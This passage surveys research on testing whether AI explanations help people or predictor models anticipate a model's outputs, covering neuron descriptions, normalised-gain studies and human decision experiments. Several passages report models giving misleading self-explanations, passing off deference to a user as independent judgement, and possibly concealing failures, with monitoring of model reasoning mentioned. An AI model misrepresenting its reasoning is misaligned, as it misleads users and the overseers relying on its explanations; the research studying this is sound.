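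Each question is built from a template, a short scenario with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a predictor that just finds the most similar example will do badly on them. A predictor should do better if it has learned how the details affect the target model's answers. For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar training questions, the target model's answers to them and, in most conditions, explanations of those answers. As in Hase and Bansal's test, it never received an explanation for the test question.

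GPT-4 had to estimate the probability that the target model would answer yes. If the true probability is y and the estimate is ŷ, the main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

y × ln(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ)).

A perfect estimate scores 0, and higher is worse. An estimate of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 scores 0.09.

GPT-4 typically made the same error, and explanations made almost no difference. The four kinds tested were the target model's own reasons, similar questions with different answers, and two kinds of feature attribution written out as lists of words. For one target model, the average score was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with each kind. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them.

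Mills and colleagues also gave GPT-4 explanations of a simple artificial model whose rule they knew, to check whether it could use explanations at all. A vague description of the rule cut the score from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, which suggests that the explanations of the real models contained little it could use. Both target models were small even by 2023 standards, so the result is weak evidence about explanations by current models.

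Ten people, each working 40 hours, answered a sample of the same questions. Overall, explanations made no clear difference to how well they predicted either. On questions about hiring, though, some explanations improved people's predictions but made no difference to GPT-4's.

During screening, an explanation may fail to improve an agent's predictions because it contains nothing useful, or because the agent is a strong predictor that had already worked out from the examples what the explanation states. In the second case, the explanation could still help people who hadn't worked it out. Mills and colleagues therefore think their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to approve a useless one.

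### Scoring descriptions of a model's parts

Researchers need predictor models to explain every part of a network. In the 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI produced an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and described in a sentence what the neuron seemed to respond to. A predictor model then received only the description and some text, and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. The explanation's score was the correlation between the estimated and actual responses.

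Suppose a neuron's description is "responds to years". For a five-word passage with one year in it, the predictor estimates responses of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. If the actual responses are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, the correlation is 0.97. Correlation ignores overall scale, so the predictor only has to identify which words produce stronger responses.

Estimating a number for every word is slow and expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues, proposed cheaper tests. In one, the predictor reads whole passages and judges which would activate the part. In another, it judges whether someone has highlighted the right words in a passage. Both tests use yes-or-no questions, so one short answer covers a whole passage.

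By then, many researchers had moved from neurons to the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a larger number of components that are easier to interpret. Even a good description of a component may not help anyone predict what the network will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by asking predictors whether an edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also consult one of three tools that describe the target model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature.

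None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever included the causal link between them, which on Woodward's account is the explanation. One tool describes internal activity in free text, and its output included an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

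### Normalised gain on 18 target models

The most favourable evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. They had five models predict how a target model would answer when details of a case, such as a patient or an employee, were slightly changed. The five models predicted first without the target's explanation of its original answer, then with it. The 7,000 pairs of cases came equally from seven datasets, one of which consisted of moral dilemmas.

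The main score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Qwen 3 32B, a medium-sized model from Alibaba, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 10.2 points out of a possible 28.8. The predictors therefore made just over a third fewer errors, even counting the new errors the explanations caused.

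The table shows results for six of the models, as percentages. The last column is the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
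| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. A version of Gemma 3 far smaller than the leading models of the time scored highest.

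In one highly misleading case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although a reader who trusted its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

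The share of highly misleading explanations ranged from about 5% to 15%. These figures may overstate how often explanations mislead, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases were probably just hard to predict.

Random variation in the target models' answers limits the score. If a model answers yes nine times out of ten, even a perfect explanation can't make predictions of its next answer more than 90% accurate on average. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the target models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the most common answer. Its normalised gain would be 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of about 35%. The explanations therefore achieved a little under half of the possible gain for Qwen and a little under two fifths for Gemma.

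### Whether the gain comes from self-knowledge

A predictor might improve with any sensible explanation, whether or not it describes the target model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they reach their answers.

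In one case, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked about a similar employee who had more education and had been there longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer when given its own explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

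Explanations by models from other families still produced between 88% and 95% of the average gain. This suggests that most of the benefit came from information any competent model could have provided, such as a list of the risk factors for heart disease. The rest could reflect self-knowledge, but a model might also explain its own answers more accurately simply because it weighs the evidence the same way when it explains as when it answers.

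Part of the gain may not come from the content of the explanations. Without explanations, predictors too often expected the target model to change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B, as the predictor, wrongly forecast a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. Mayne and colleagues see this as explanations correcting a bias in the predictor. But any text that argues for the original answer might have the same effect. A control explanation that firmly defends the answer without naming any features of the case would help test this.

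### Feature attributions against written reasons

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth used GPT-5 mini as a predictor model to compare different kinds of explanations. It predicted how three small language models would answer a second question about a passage. Some explanations were feature attributions that the researchers had put into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by those sentences. Others were reasons that the models themselves gave.

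The researchers calculated the attributions with MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. The table shows the gain in percentage points, counting only predictions that exactly matched the target model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
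| Sentence and key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Adding the key words to a sentence roughly halved the gain for two of the three models, and the words alone did not help. Rewriting the attributions in smoother prose removed most of the benefit, though a forced choice would probably have favoured the smoother version. It is unclear why that version helped less, since the rewriting may have lost details that the predictor needed.

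The large gain from reasoning written before the answer may partly be leakage, because the reasoning can contain the answer to the new question without explaining how the target model works. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The target model's reasoning stated that the passage doesn't mention this office, and GPT-5 mini correctly switched from a made-up date to "no answer".

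Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, most of the benefit was not specific to the model that wrote the explanation.

The two studies had conflicting results for reasoning written before the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that it helped predictors less than the explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users. The reasoning was five times as long as the explanations, and they suggest that the relevant reasons were harder to find in it. Hong and Roth asked about facts in a passage, and step-by-step reasoning about one question can supply facts for the next. A ranking of explanation types from one task may therefore not hold on another.

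As another check, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate the target model, with and without its explanations, and measured whether the explanations improved the imitation. Only reasoning written before the answer helped consistently. The two tests ranked the target models differently on sentence attributions, which had worked well with GPT-5 mini. The correlations between the tests rest on only three models, but they suggest that an explanation can help a reader who can see it and still be of little use for learning how a model behaves.

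### Predictors that don't need the explanation

A capable predictor can often work out the target model's answer without help. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), using four predictors of up to 15 billion parameters. The target models classified short texts, for example by a person's profession. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the target model had got half of the items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%.

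Predictors given only the class names, with no explanation or examples of the target model's behaviour, scored above 70% on several datasets, which required reproducing at least 40% of the target model's errors. Presumably, the same texts confuse many language models. Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. For texts about medical professions, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet the average scores were identical. Explicitly telling the predictors to imitate the target model generally lowered their scores.

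Experimenters can hide the class names, so that the predictor has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1" and learn from the explanations what each class is. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that leak the class names. They invented an explanation that only states the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the model decides, but it reveals which class is which, and it beat every real method. They recommend including a worthless explanation of this kind in any test with hidden names, to check for leakage.

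Explanations helped most on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors did worse without help. Explanations of easy tasks may therefore look useless when they are not. Poché and colleagues did not test larger predictors, which might use explanations better but would also need them less.

Mayne and colleagues' results show this second effect. Explanations raised the accuracy of their weakest predictor from 65% to 77%, and of their strongest from 79% to 84%. The difference remains after dividing each gain by the maximum possible improvement, which gives 34% for the weakest predictor and 23% for the strongest. Normalised gains from studies with different predictors therefore aren't comparable, and a study could report a higher score by using a weaker predictor.

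One reply is that stronger predictors are still more accurate than weaker ones when they have the explanation, so they give a better estimate of how much anyone could know about the target model. Another is to choose questions that a strong predictor gets wrong without the explanation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* keeps only changed questions on which the target model and the predictor disagree about the correct answer. This makes the explanation matter, but the score then describes unusual cases and is weak evidence about everyday use.

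Models may also pick up on cues that people miss. When Hase and colleagues took T5's place, they predicted human answers better than T5 did, but predicted the target model's answers worse. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 predicted answers better than people did on almost every topic. An explanation could therefore pass an automated test because of a regularity in its wording that no human reader would notice. This matters less when the intended reader is a model, as when companies use language models to monitor the reasoning of other models. When an explanation is meant for people, only a test on people can rule out this problem.

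Averages can also hide important failures. Gemma 3 12B's explanations helped predictors overall but made their predictions worse on moral dilemmas, with a normalised gain of −30%. Mayne and colleagues also looked for case features associated with highly misleading explanations. On the breast cancer recurrence task, all five predictors were wrong 1.8 times as often when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Differences in age, sex or race had no such effect when predicting income, so the explanations did not seem to obscure a reliance on those attributes.

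Breaking results down this way can reveal a weakness that shows up regularly in the test questions, but not one that appears once in a million conversations or one that a model conceals only when it has something to gain. Mayne and colleagues concede that an average may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious.

### Training models on simulation scores

A score computed without human readers can also serve as a training target. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, rewarding explanations that helped T5 predict the output and penalising those that leaked it. On the common-sense questions, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75% for one model. Under their more stable training method, only one of the four changes in the leakage-adjusted score was statistically significant.

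Much larger gains came in 2026, when Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained models of up to 235 billion parameters. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, they add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and record the target model's reasoning and answer. A predictor uses these to predict what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the target model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it. Training favours the reasoning that led to a correct prediction. The rewriting step made the method about five times as fast as rewarding good reasoning alone.

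On one dataset, the predictor detected 12% of the cases where a cue changed the answer before training and 87% after it, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. In one example, the user describes eating their husband's last doughnut and suggests that it was no big deal. Before training, the target model agreed and presented this as its own judgement. Afterwards, its reasoning stated that the act was wrong but that it would go along with the user's view. The training made the model open about deferring to the user but did not make it defer less.

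The improvement extended to cues that the model hadn't seen in training, but only to those that pointed towards an answer. For these, the combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72%. It rose only from 53% to 57% for unseen cues that pointed away from an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

Training raised accuracy on ordinary changed questions by about two points, but even that gain didn't always come from better explanations. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose just as much for a predictor that never saw the reasoning. The target model's answers had become easier to predict, but its explanations hadn't improved. An experimenter who measured accuracy only when the predictor saw the explanation would have missed this.

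Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer the same yes-or-no questions about edits to their own conversations. The models' predictions improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on questions with planted hints, which they had not seen in training. Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. A model apparently doesn't become able to explain its own behaviour unprompted just because it can answer questions about it.

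*Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes scoring self-explanations by how well an outside predictor can use them. It points out that an explanation can be good even if the behaviour it describes is bad. A model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" has a poor policy, but if it describes the policy accurately, people will know when to expect a needless refusal.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model on human decisions to predict what people will decide after reading a text and an explanation, then uses the predictions to train a language model to write explanations. With about four human decisions per example, the predictor's error on new texts was 0.57, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%. Because it predicts people's decisions rather than a target model's outputs, it addresses the doubt about whether models read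 as people do. But a reward based on people's decisions can teach a model to persuade as easily as to inform, unless the reward also depends on whether the decisions are right.

Any of these methods could produce explanations that work only for the predictor. Hase and colleagues warned that when a model and its predictor learn together, their language may drift away from ordinary usage. Training against a fixed predictor and testing with a different one would catch some of this drift. Detecting drift that all language models share would require testing the explanations on people.

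## Experiments that compare the tests with one another and with real tasks

Experimenters usually run only one of the three tests and hope that the other two, and the end task, would lead to the same conclusion. A few experiments check this by giving people more than one test of the same explanations, or by also asking them to make real decisions.

### Five explanation methods in both simulation tests

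Hase and Bansal compared forward and counterfactual simulation, using their combination of four controls to rule out leakage and lucky guessing. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, then dropped two for failing a screening test and one for rushing. Ten students came back for a second session, making 39 sessions in total, with 1,103 answers in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test.

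In each session, a student worked with one kind of data and one kind of explanation. The data were either income records or sentences from film reviews, which a classifier labelled positive or negative. The explanations were LIME weights, Anchor rules, prototypes (the most similar stored case), decision-boundary explanations, or a composite of all four. A decision-boundary explanation shows, one edit at a time, how to change the input until the classifier labels it differently.

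In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the original. The edit changed the output half the time, so guessing would score 50%. Without explanations, students averaged 63% on this test and 70% on the forward test.

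The table shows how many percentage points students gained when they had explanations, with the 95% margin of error. Every answer counts twice, once under its kind of data and once under its test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
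| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are clearly different from zero. LIME helped with income records, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. LIME may have worked better on income records because every record has the same fields, so a weight learned from one person can apply to the next, whereas each review contains different words. Even if no explanation had any effect, 20 comparisons would produce about one false positive on average. The two positive results are therefore modest evidence, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

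Prototypes had the best result in the counterfactual test and the worst in the forward test, so an experimenter's conclusion about them would have depended on the choice of test. But students could also see the explanation on the screen in the counterfactual test, whereas they had to rely on memory in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. If so, the difference in results would come from the display rather than the kind of question.

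The reversal could also be chance. Prototypes did 12 points better in one test than in the other, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points if the two results are independent. Prototypes are also hard to compare with the other methods because the prototype method is itself a classifier, and its explanations describe that classifier rather than the neural network that LIME and Anchor explained.

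### Two edited film reviews

Hase and Bansal discuss one question where explanations helped and one where they didn't. In the first, the classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and it gave the same label to the edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Three of six answers were right without explanations, and five of six were right with LIME or a prototype.

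LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which added up to 1.04 with the baseline, and gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a word of similar meaning. The total was at least 0.81 whether or not a student kept the deduction for "sucks", far above the 0.5 needed for a positive label. The prototype was a review that called a film acceptable but not great. The prototype explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the words that mattered most to the match, and the edited sentence still contained both.

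In the second question, the classifier had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It labelled the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right with explanations, and no method scored higher with explanations than without them.

Anchor's rule for the original sentence had one condition, that the sentence contain the word "bittersweet". The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied and students had to guess. Counterfactual questions often ask what happens when a rule's condition isn't met, which an Anchor rule doesn't cover.

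LIME's weights implied the wrong answer because LIME had not identified the words that the output depended on. The baseline was 0.91, and each of the five words in the explanation had a weight smaller than 0.04. The edit replaced three of those words. Without them, the total would still be at least 0.83, so a student who trusted the weights would have predicted another positive label.

The decision-boundary explanation gave an example sentence labelled negative, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". Students couldn't tell whether the test sentence resembled it in the ways that affected the classifier's output. The prototype was another favourable review with no important words marked, so they couldn't tell what the match depended on either.

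Hase and Bansal admit that no real reviewer would write sentences like the edited ones. They kept these sentences because the classifier has to handle such inputs, but an explanation that fails on them might still work on ordinary reviews.

### What the wide margins permit

Each combination of data and explanation had only about four sessions, so the margins of error are wide. On film reviews, the decision-boundary explanations could have done anything from lowering accuracy by 15 points to raising it by 11, and the composite anything from lowering it by 7 to raising it by 15. The experiment couldn't detect an effect from these explanations, but with so few sessions that doesn't show that they fail.

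The results don't support a ranking either. On income records, LIME's gain was 11 points larger than the smallest gain, the composite's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. Halving the margins would take roughly four times as many students. More students wouldn't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions, because everyone who worked with the same kind of data answered the same questions.

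Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. LIME got the highest average for both film reviews (4.8) and income records (5.4). The composite came second for both, although it had no clear effect on accuracy. Prototypes got the lowest average for income records (4.2).

Hase and Bansal tested whether ratings predict accuracy by comparing each rating in the counterfactual test with whether the student then answered correctly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. They found no evidence of a link, but warn that they haven't shown there is none. At the top of these ranges, an explanation rated 6 would be associated with about 15 more correct answers per 100 than one rated 3, which would be a useful link.

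Other studies are evidence against a strong link. Plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision in the tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings tracked accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

*Rules or Weights?* had 340 participants, which makes its comparison of the two simulation tests firmer. On wines, the tests agreed when the explanation was hidden and people predicted from memory. The group that had learned from weights predicted 72% of outputs, compared with 64% for the tree group, and also made more successful edits. Neither dataset produced a clear reversal like the one for prototypes. On mushrooms, however, the tree group led by 13 points in prediction when the explanation was visible, and the editing test alone would not have shown this lead.

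### Ratings, predictions and formal measures of heatmaps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of evidence about heatmaps: people's opinions of them, how well people predicted the classifier's output, and scores on mathematical metrics computed without participants. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each saw heatmaps from only one method (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME).

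In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images of the same class with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of images in that class the classifier labels correctly, then predicted which of six new images it would label correctly. At the end, they rated how satisfied they were with the heatmaps and how much they trusted the heatmaps and the classifier. The task resembles forward simulation, but participants predicted whether the classifier would be right rather than which label it would give.

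The researchers also scored the heatmaps on seven formal measures of faithfulness, conciseness, stability and overlap with the object in the picture.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about new images (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Formal measures on which it was best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

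The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Participants with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy better than those with LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and predicted its success on new images better than those with LIME. Guided Backpropagation did best on the formal measures, and Kares and colleagues had expected it to do best with people too.

Even among measures of faithfulness, the best heatmap method depended on which measure was used. Guided Backpropagation did best on a measure that blacks out pixels from the most important to the least and records how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Grad-CAM did best on another, which restores the pixels to a blurred image in the same order and records how fast confidence rises.

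Satisfaction did not differ between the methods, perhaps because each participant saw only one kind of heatmap and had nothing to compare it with. Kares and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. A forced choice might therefore have agreed with the prediction task, unlike the separate ratings.

Grad-CAM's advantage is also small, at two or three points, and may come partly from how the heatmaps looked. Participants saw the original photograph clearly beneath the Grad-CAM colours, but only faintly with LIME and not at all with Guided Backpropagation. Kares and colleagues tried to compensate by displaying the original above every heatmap. They had no group without heatmaps, so the study can't show whether any of the three helped.

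They also checked whether participants estimated accuracy better for classes whose heatmaps scored well on the formal measures. The results were inconsistent. For Guided Backpropagation, better scores on the blacking-out measure were associated with better estimates, but better scores on another faithfulness measure were associated with worse ones. The study made 21 comparisons using only 12 classes, so some of these results are probably due to chance.

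### Preferences that reversed when people had to decide

Agreement between the tests would matter less if one of them reliably predicted success on the end task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) looked for such a link in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI answered the same question correctly 75% of the time.

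The AI's explanations showed either four photographs of meals that it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers class the ingredient lists as rule-based because the reader reasons from general facts about ingredients to the particular meal. Readers could spot the AI's mistakes from either kind of explanation. For example, one list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets, and in another case the AI compared churros with chocolate sauce to sweet potato fries.

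In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and judged the fat content themselves. Everyone in these two groups saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Task and measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
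|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this kind | 62 | 38 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64 | 64 |
| Deciding: preferred this kind | 37 | 63 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78 | 81 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63 | 48 |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred examples, while people who made the decisions themselves preferred ingredient lists. The second group also trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful, even though they caught more of the AI's errors with examples. A developer who relied on their preferences would therefore have chosen the explanation that left more errors uncorrected. The people who only predicted the AI's decisions did prefer the explanation that was more useful for catching errors, but a developer would have needed the second experiment to know that.

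The two kinds of explanation had equal scores in the prediction task, and they also led to almost the same overall accuracy in the decision task, about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredient lists, because the AI was right three times out of four. But the prediction scores did not reveal the difference in how often people caught errors. Looking only at the meals with faulty explanations would not have revealed it either, since people correctly predicted the AI's decisions on those meals 40% of the time with examples and 41% with ingredient lists.

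The second experiment had two smaller baseline groups. People without the AI were right 46% of the time, and people who saw its recommendations without explanations were right 68% of the time. Explanations of either kind raised this to 74%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments with the same main results, but the evidence is still narrow. The AI made only six errors, three in each half, so each person's score for catching errors with a given kind of explanation is based on three meals. The prediction task had no group without explanations, so it measured accuracy, not simulatability gain. Comparing two kinds of explanation can provide one example of a mismatch but can't show how often mismatches happen.

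### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both how well people predicted a model's output and how well the same people made decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices, most of them using a model that computed a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some of those given the model saw its weights, and others saw only its inputs and output.

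The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price after rounding. Any difference between groups on those apartments therefore came from how the screen presented the model, not from the quality of its predictions.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would give, saw the price it gave, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing the model's price. They also reported more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, but they followed its advice no more closely. This made their estimates less accurate, because the model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than people did on their own.

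The researchers then tested whether people who understood the model could correct it. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though they were in the best position to notice the problem. A second experiment with prices closer to the national median had the same result.

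Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or written. Participants made their own estimate with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. The model's price for the odd apartment was far too high, so an accurate guess left participants looking at a number that was also far too high. If anchoring was the cause, doing well in the forward simulation made their own estimates worse. The other is that the weights distracted participants from the apartment itself, so they didn't notice its strange layout.

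In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model. This result is consistent with both causes, because their earlier estimates had replaced the anchor and they had already looked at each apartment without distraction.

In the fourth experiment, participants didn't guess the model's price, which removed that anchor, but people who saw the weights still corrected the model less. The researchers showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants made larger corrections, and seeing the weights no longer made a clear difference for them. Distraction is therefore the better-supported cause, although anchoring may have contributed in the first two experiments.

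The message contained no information about how the model worked, yet it helped people correct the model more than seeing its weights did. In forward simulation, people score well by reproducing the model's output, including its mistakes. To correct a mistake, they also need to know about apartments and be attentive enough to use that knowledge.

People who saw all eight of the model's weights were the worst at guessing what price the model would predict, and in the first two experiments they also made the least accurate estimates of ordinary apartments' prices. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and hadn't planned to test it. It suggests that forward simulation could help weed out a confusing presentation, even if it can't identify the one that leads to the best decisions.

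### How much explanations change decisions

A test can predict success on an end task only if explanations differ in how much they help with that task. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that the differences may often be small. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37% of questions correctly on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. The explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. Judging from the published statistics, the experiment had about 27 participants, too few to rule out a small benefit.

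*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed the AI more often when they saw its explanations. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which may be why overall accuracy hardly changed. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. If it holds, people could choose an explanation in a forced-choice test because it is persuasive, and make more mistakes with it for the same reason.

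*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports slightly more favourable results. It measures how often people accept correct advice or reject incorrect advice. They did so in 61.8% of decisions with only the AI's overall advice and in 63.9% with explanations added. Adding separate advice based on each type of input, without explanations, gave 63.1%, and adding both gave 66.9%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it.

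If the best and worst explanations differ by two or three points on the end task, they would be hard to rank even with a good simulation test. Hase and Bansal's margins of error were three to five times as large as that difference.

### Whether a simple test is still worth running

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch in their results to attention. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but when judging a meal they can look at the recommendation and skip the explanation. A prediction task therefore shows what an explanation can do for people who study it, while the explanation's effect in practice also depends on whether people read it carefully.

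This account fits the participants' preferences. In the prediction task, 61% of participants said that the ingredient lists took more thought than the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who had to think through the explanations preferred the easier kind, while people who could avoid doing so relied on the AI's recommendation and may have taken the harder kind as a sign of competence.

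They found some support when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight of the 11 preferred examples, like the people in the prediction task and unlike the online participants who had made the same decisions in silence. Talking about the explanations may have forced people to pay attention to them. But 11 people, mostly graduate students, are weak evidence. Many also found errors easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of what happened online.

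None of these experiments measured attention directly. An experimenter could do so by hiding each explanation behind a button and recording who opens it and for how long. If decision results matched those of the prediction task only among people who read the explanations carefully, attention would be the likely cause of the difference.

The main defence of prediction tests is that explanations that fail them are unlikely to help with real tasks, even though passing may not carry over. Baer and colleagues call predicting the AI's decisions "a minimal requirement", since explanations that can't help people do this in a controlled setting with nothing else to rely on are unlikely to improve real decisions. *CoAX* (2026), which models how people reason with feature attributions, likewise describes understanding the AI's predictions as a prerequisite for working with it effectively.

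Popowski and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for part of this defence in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*. They compared what 1,250 people believed about an algorithm's objective with how well those people predicted its behaviour. People whose beliefs matched the true objective completely were right 97.5% of the time, and those whose beliefs matched it closely were right 90% of the time. Someone who predicts badly therefore probably doesn't understand the algorithm. Good predictions are less certain evidence of understanding, because 8% of participants scored at least 80% although their beliefs had little or nothing to do with the true objective.

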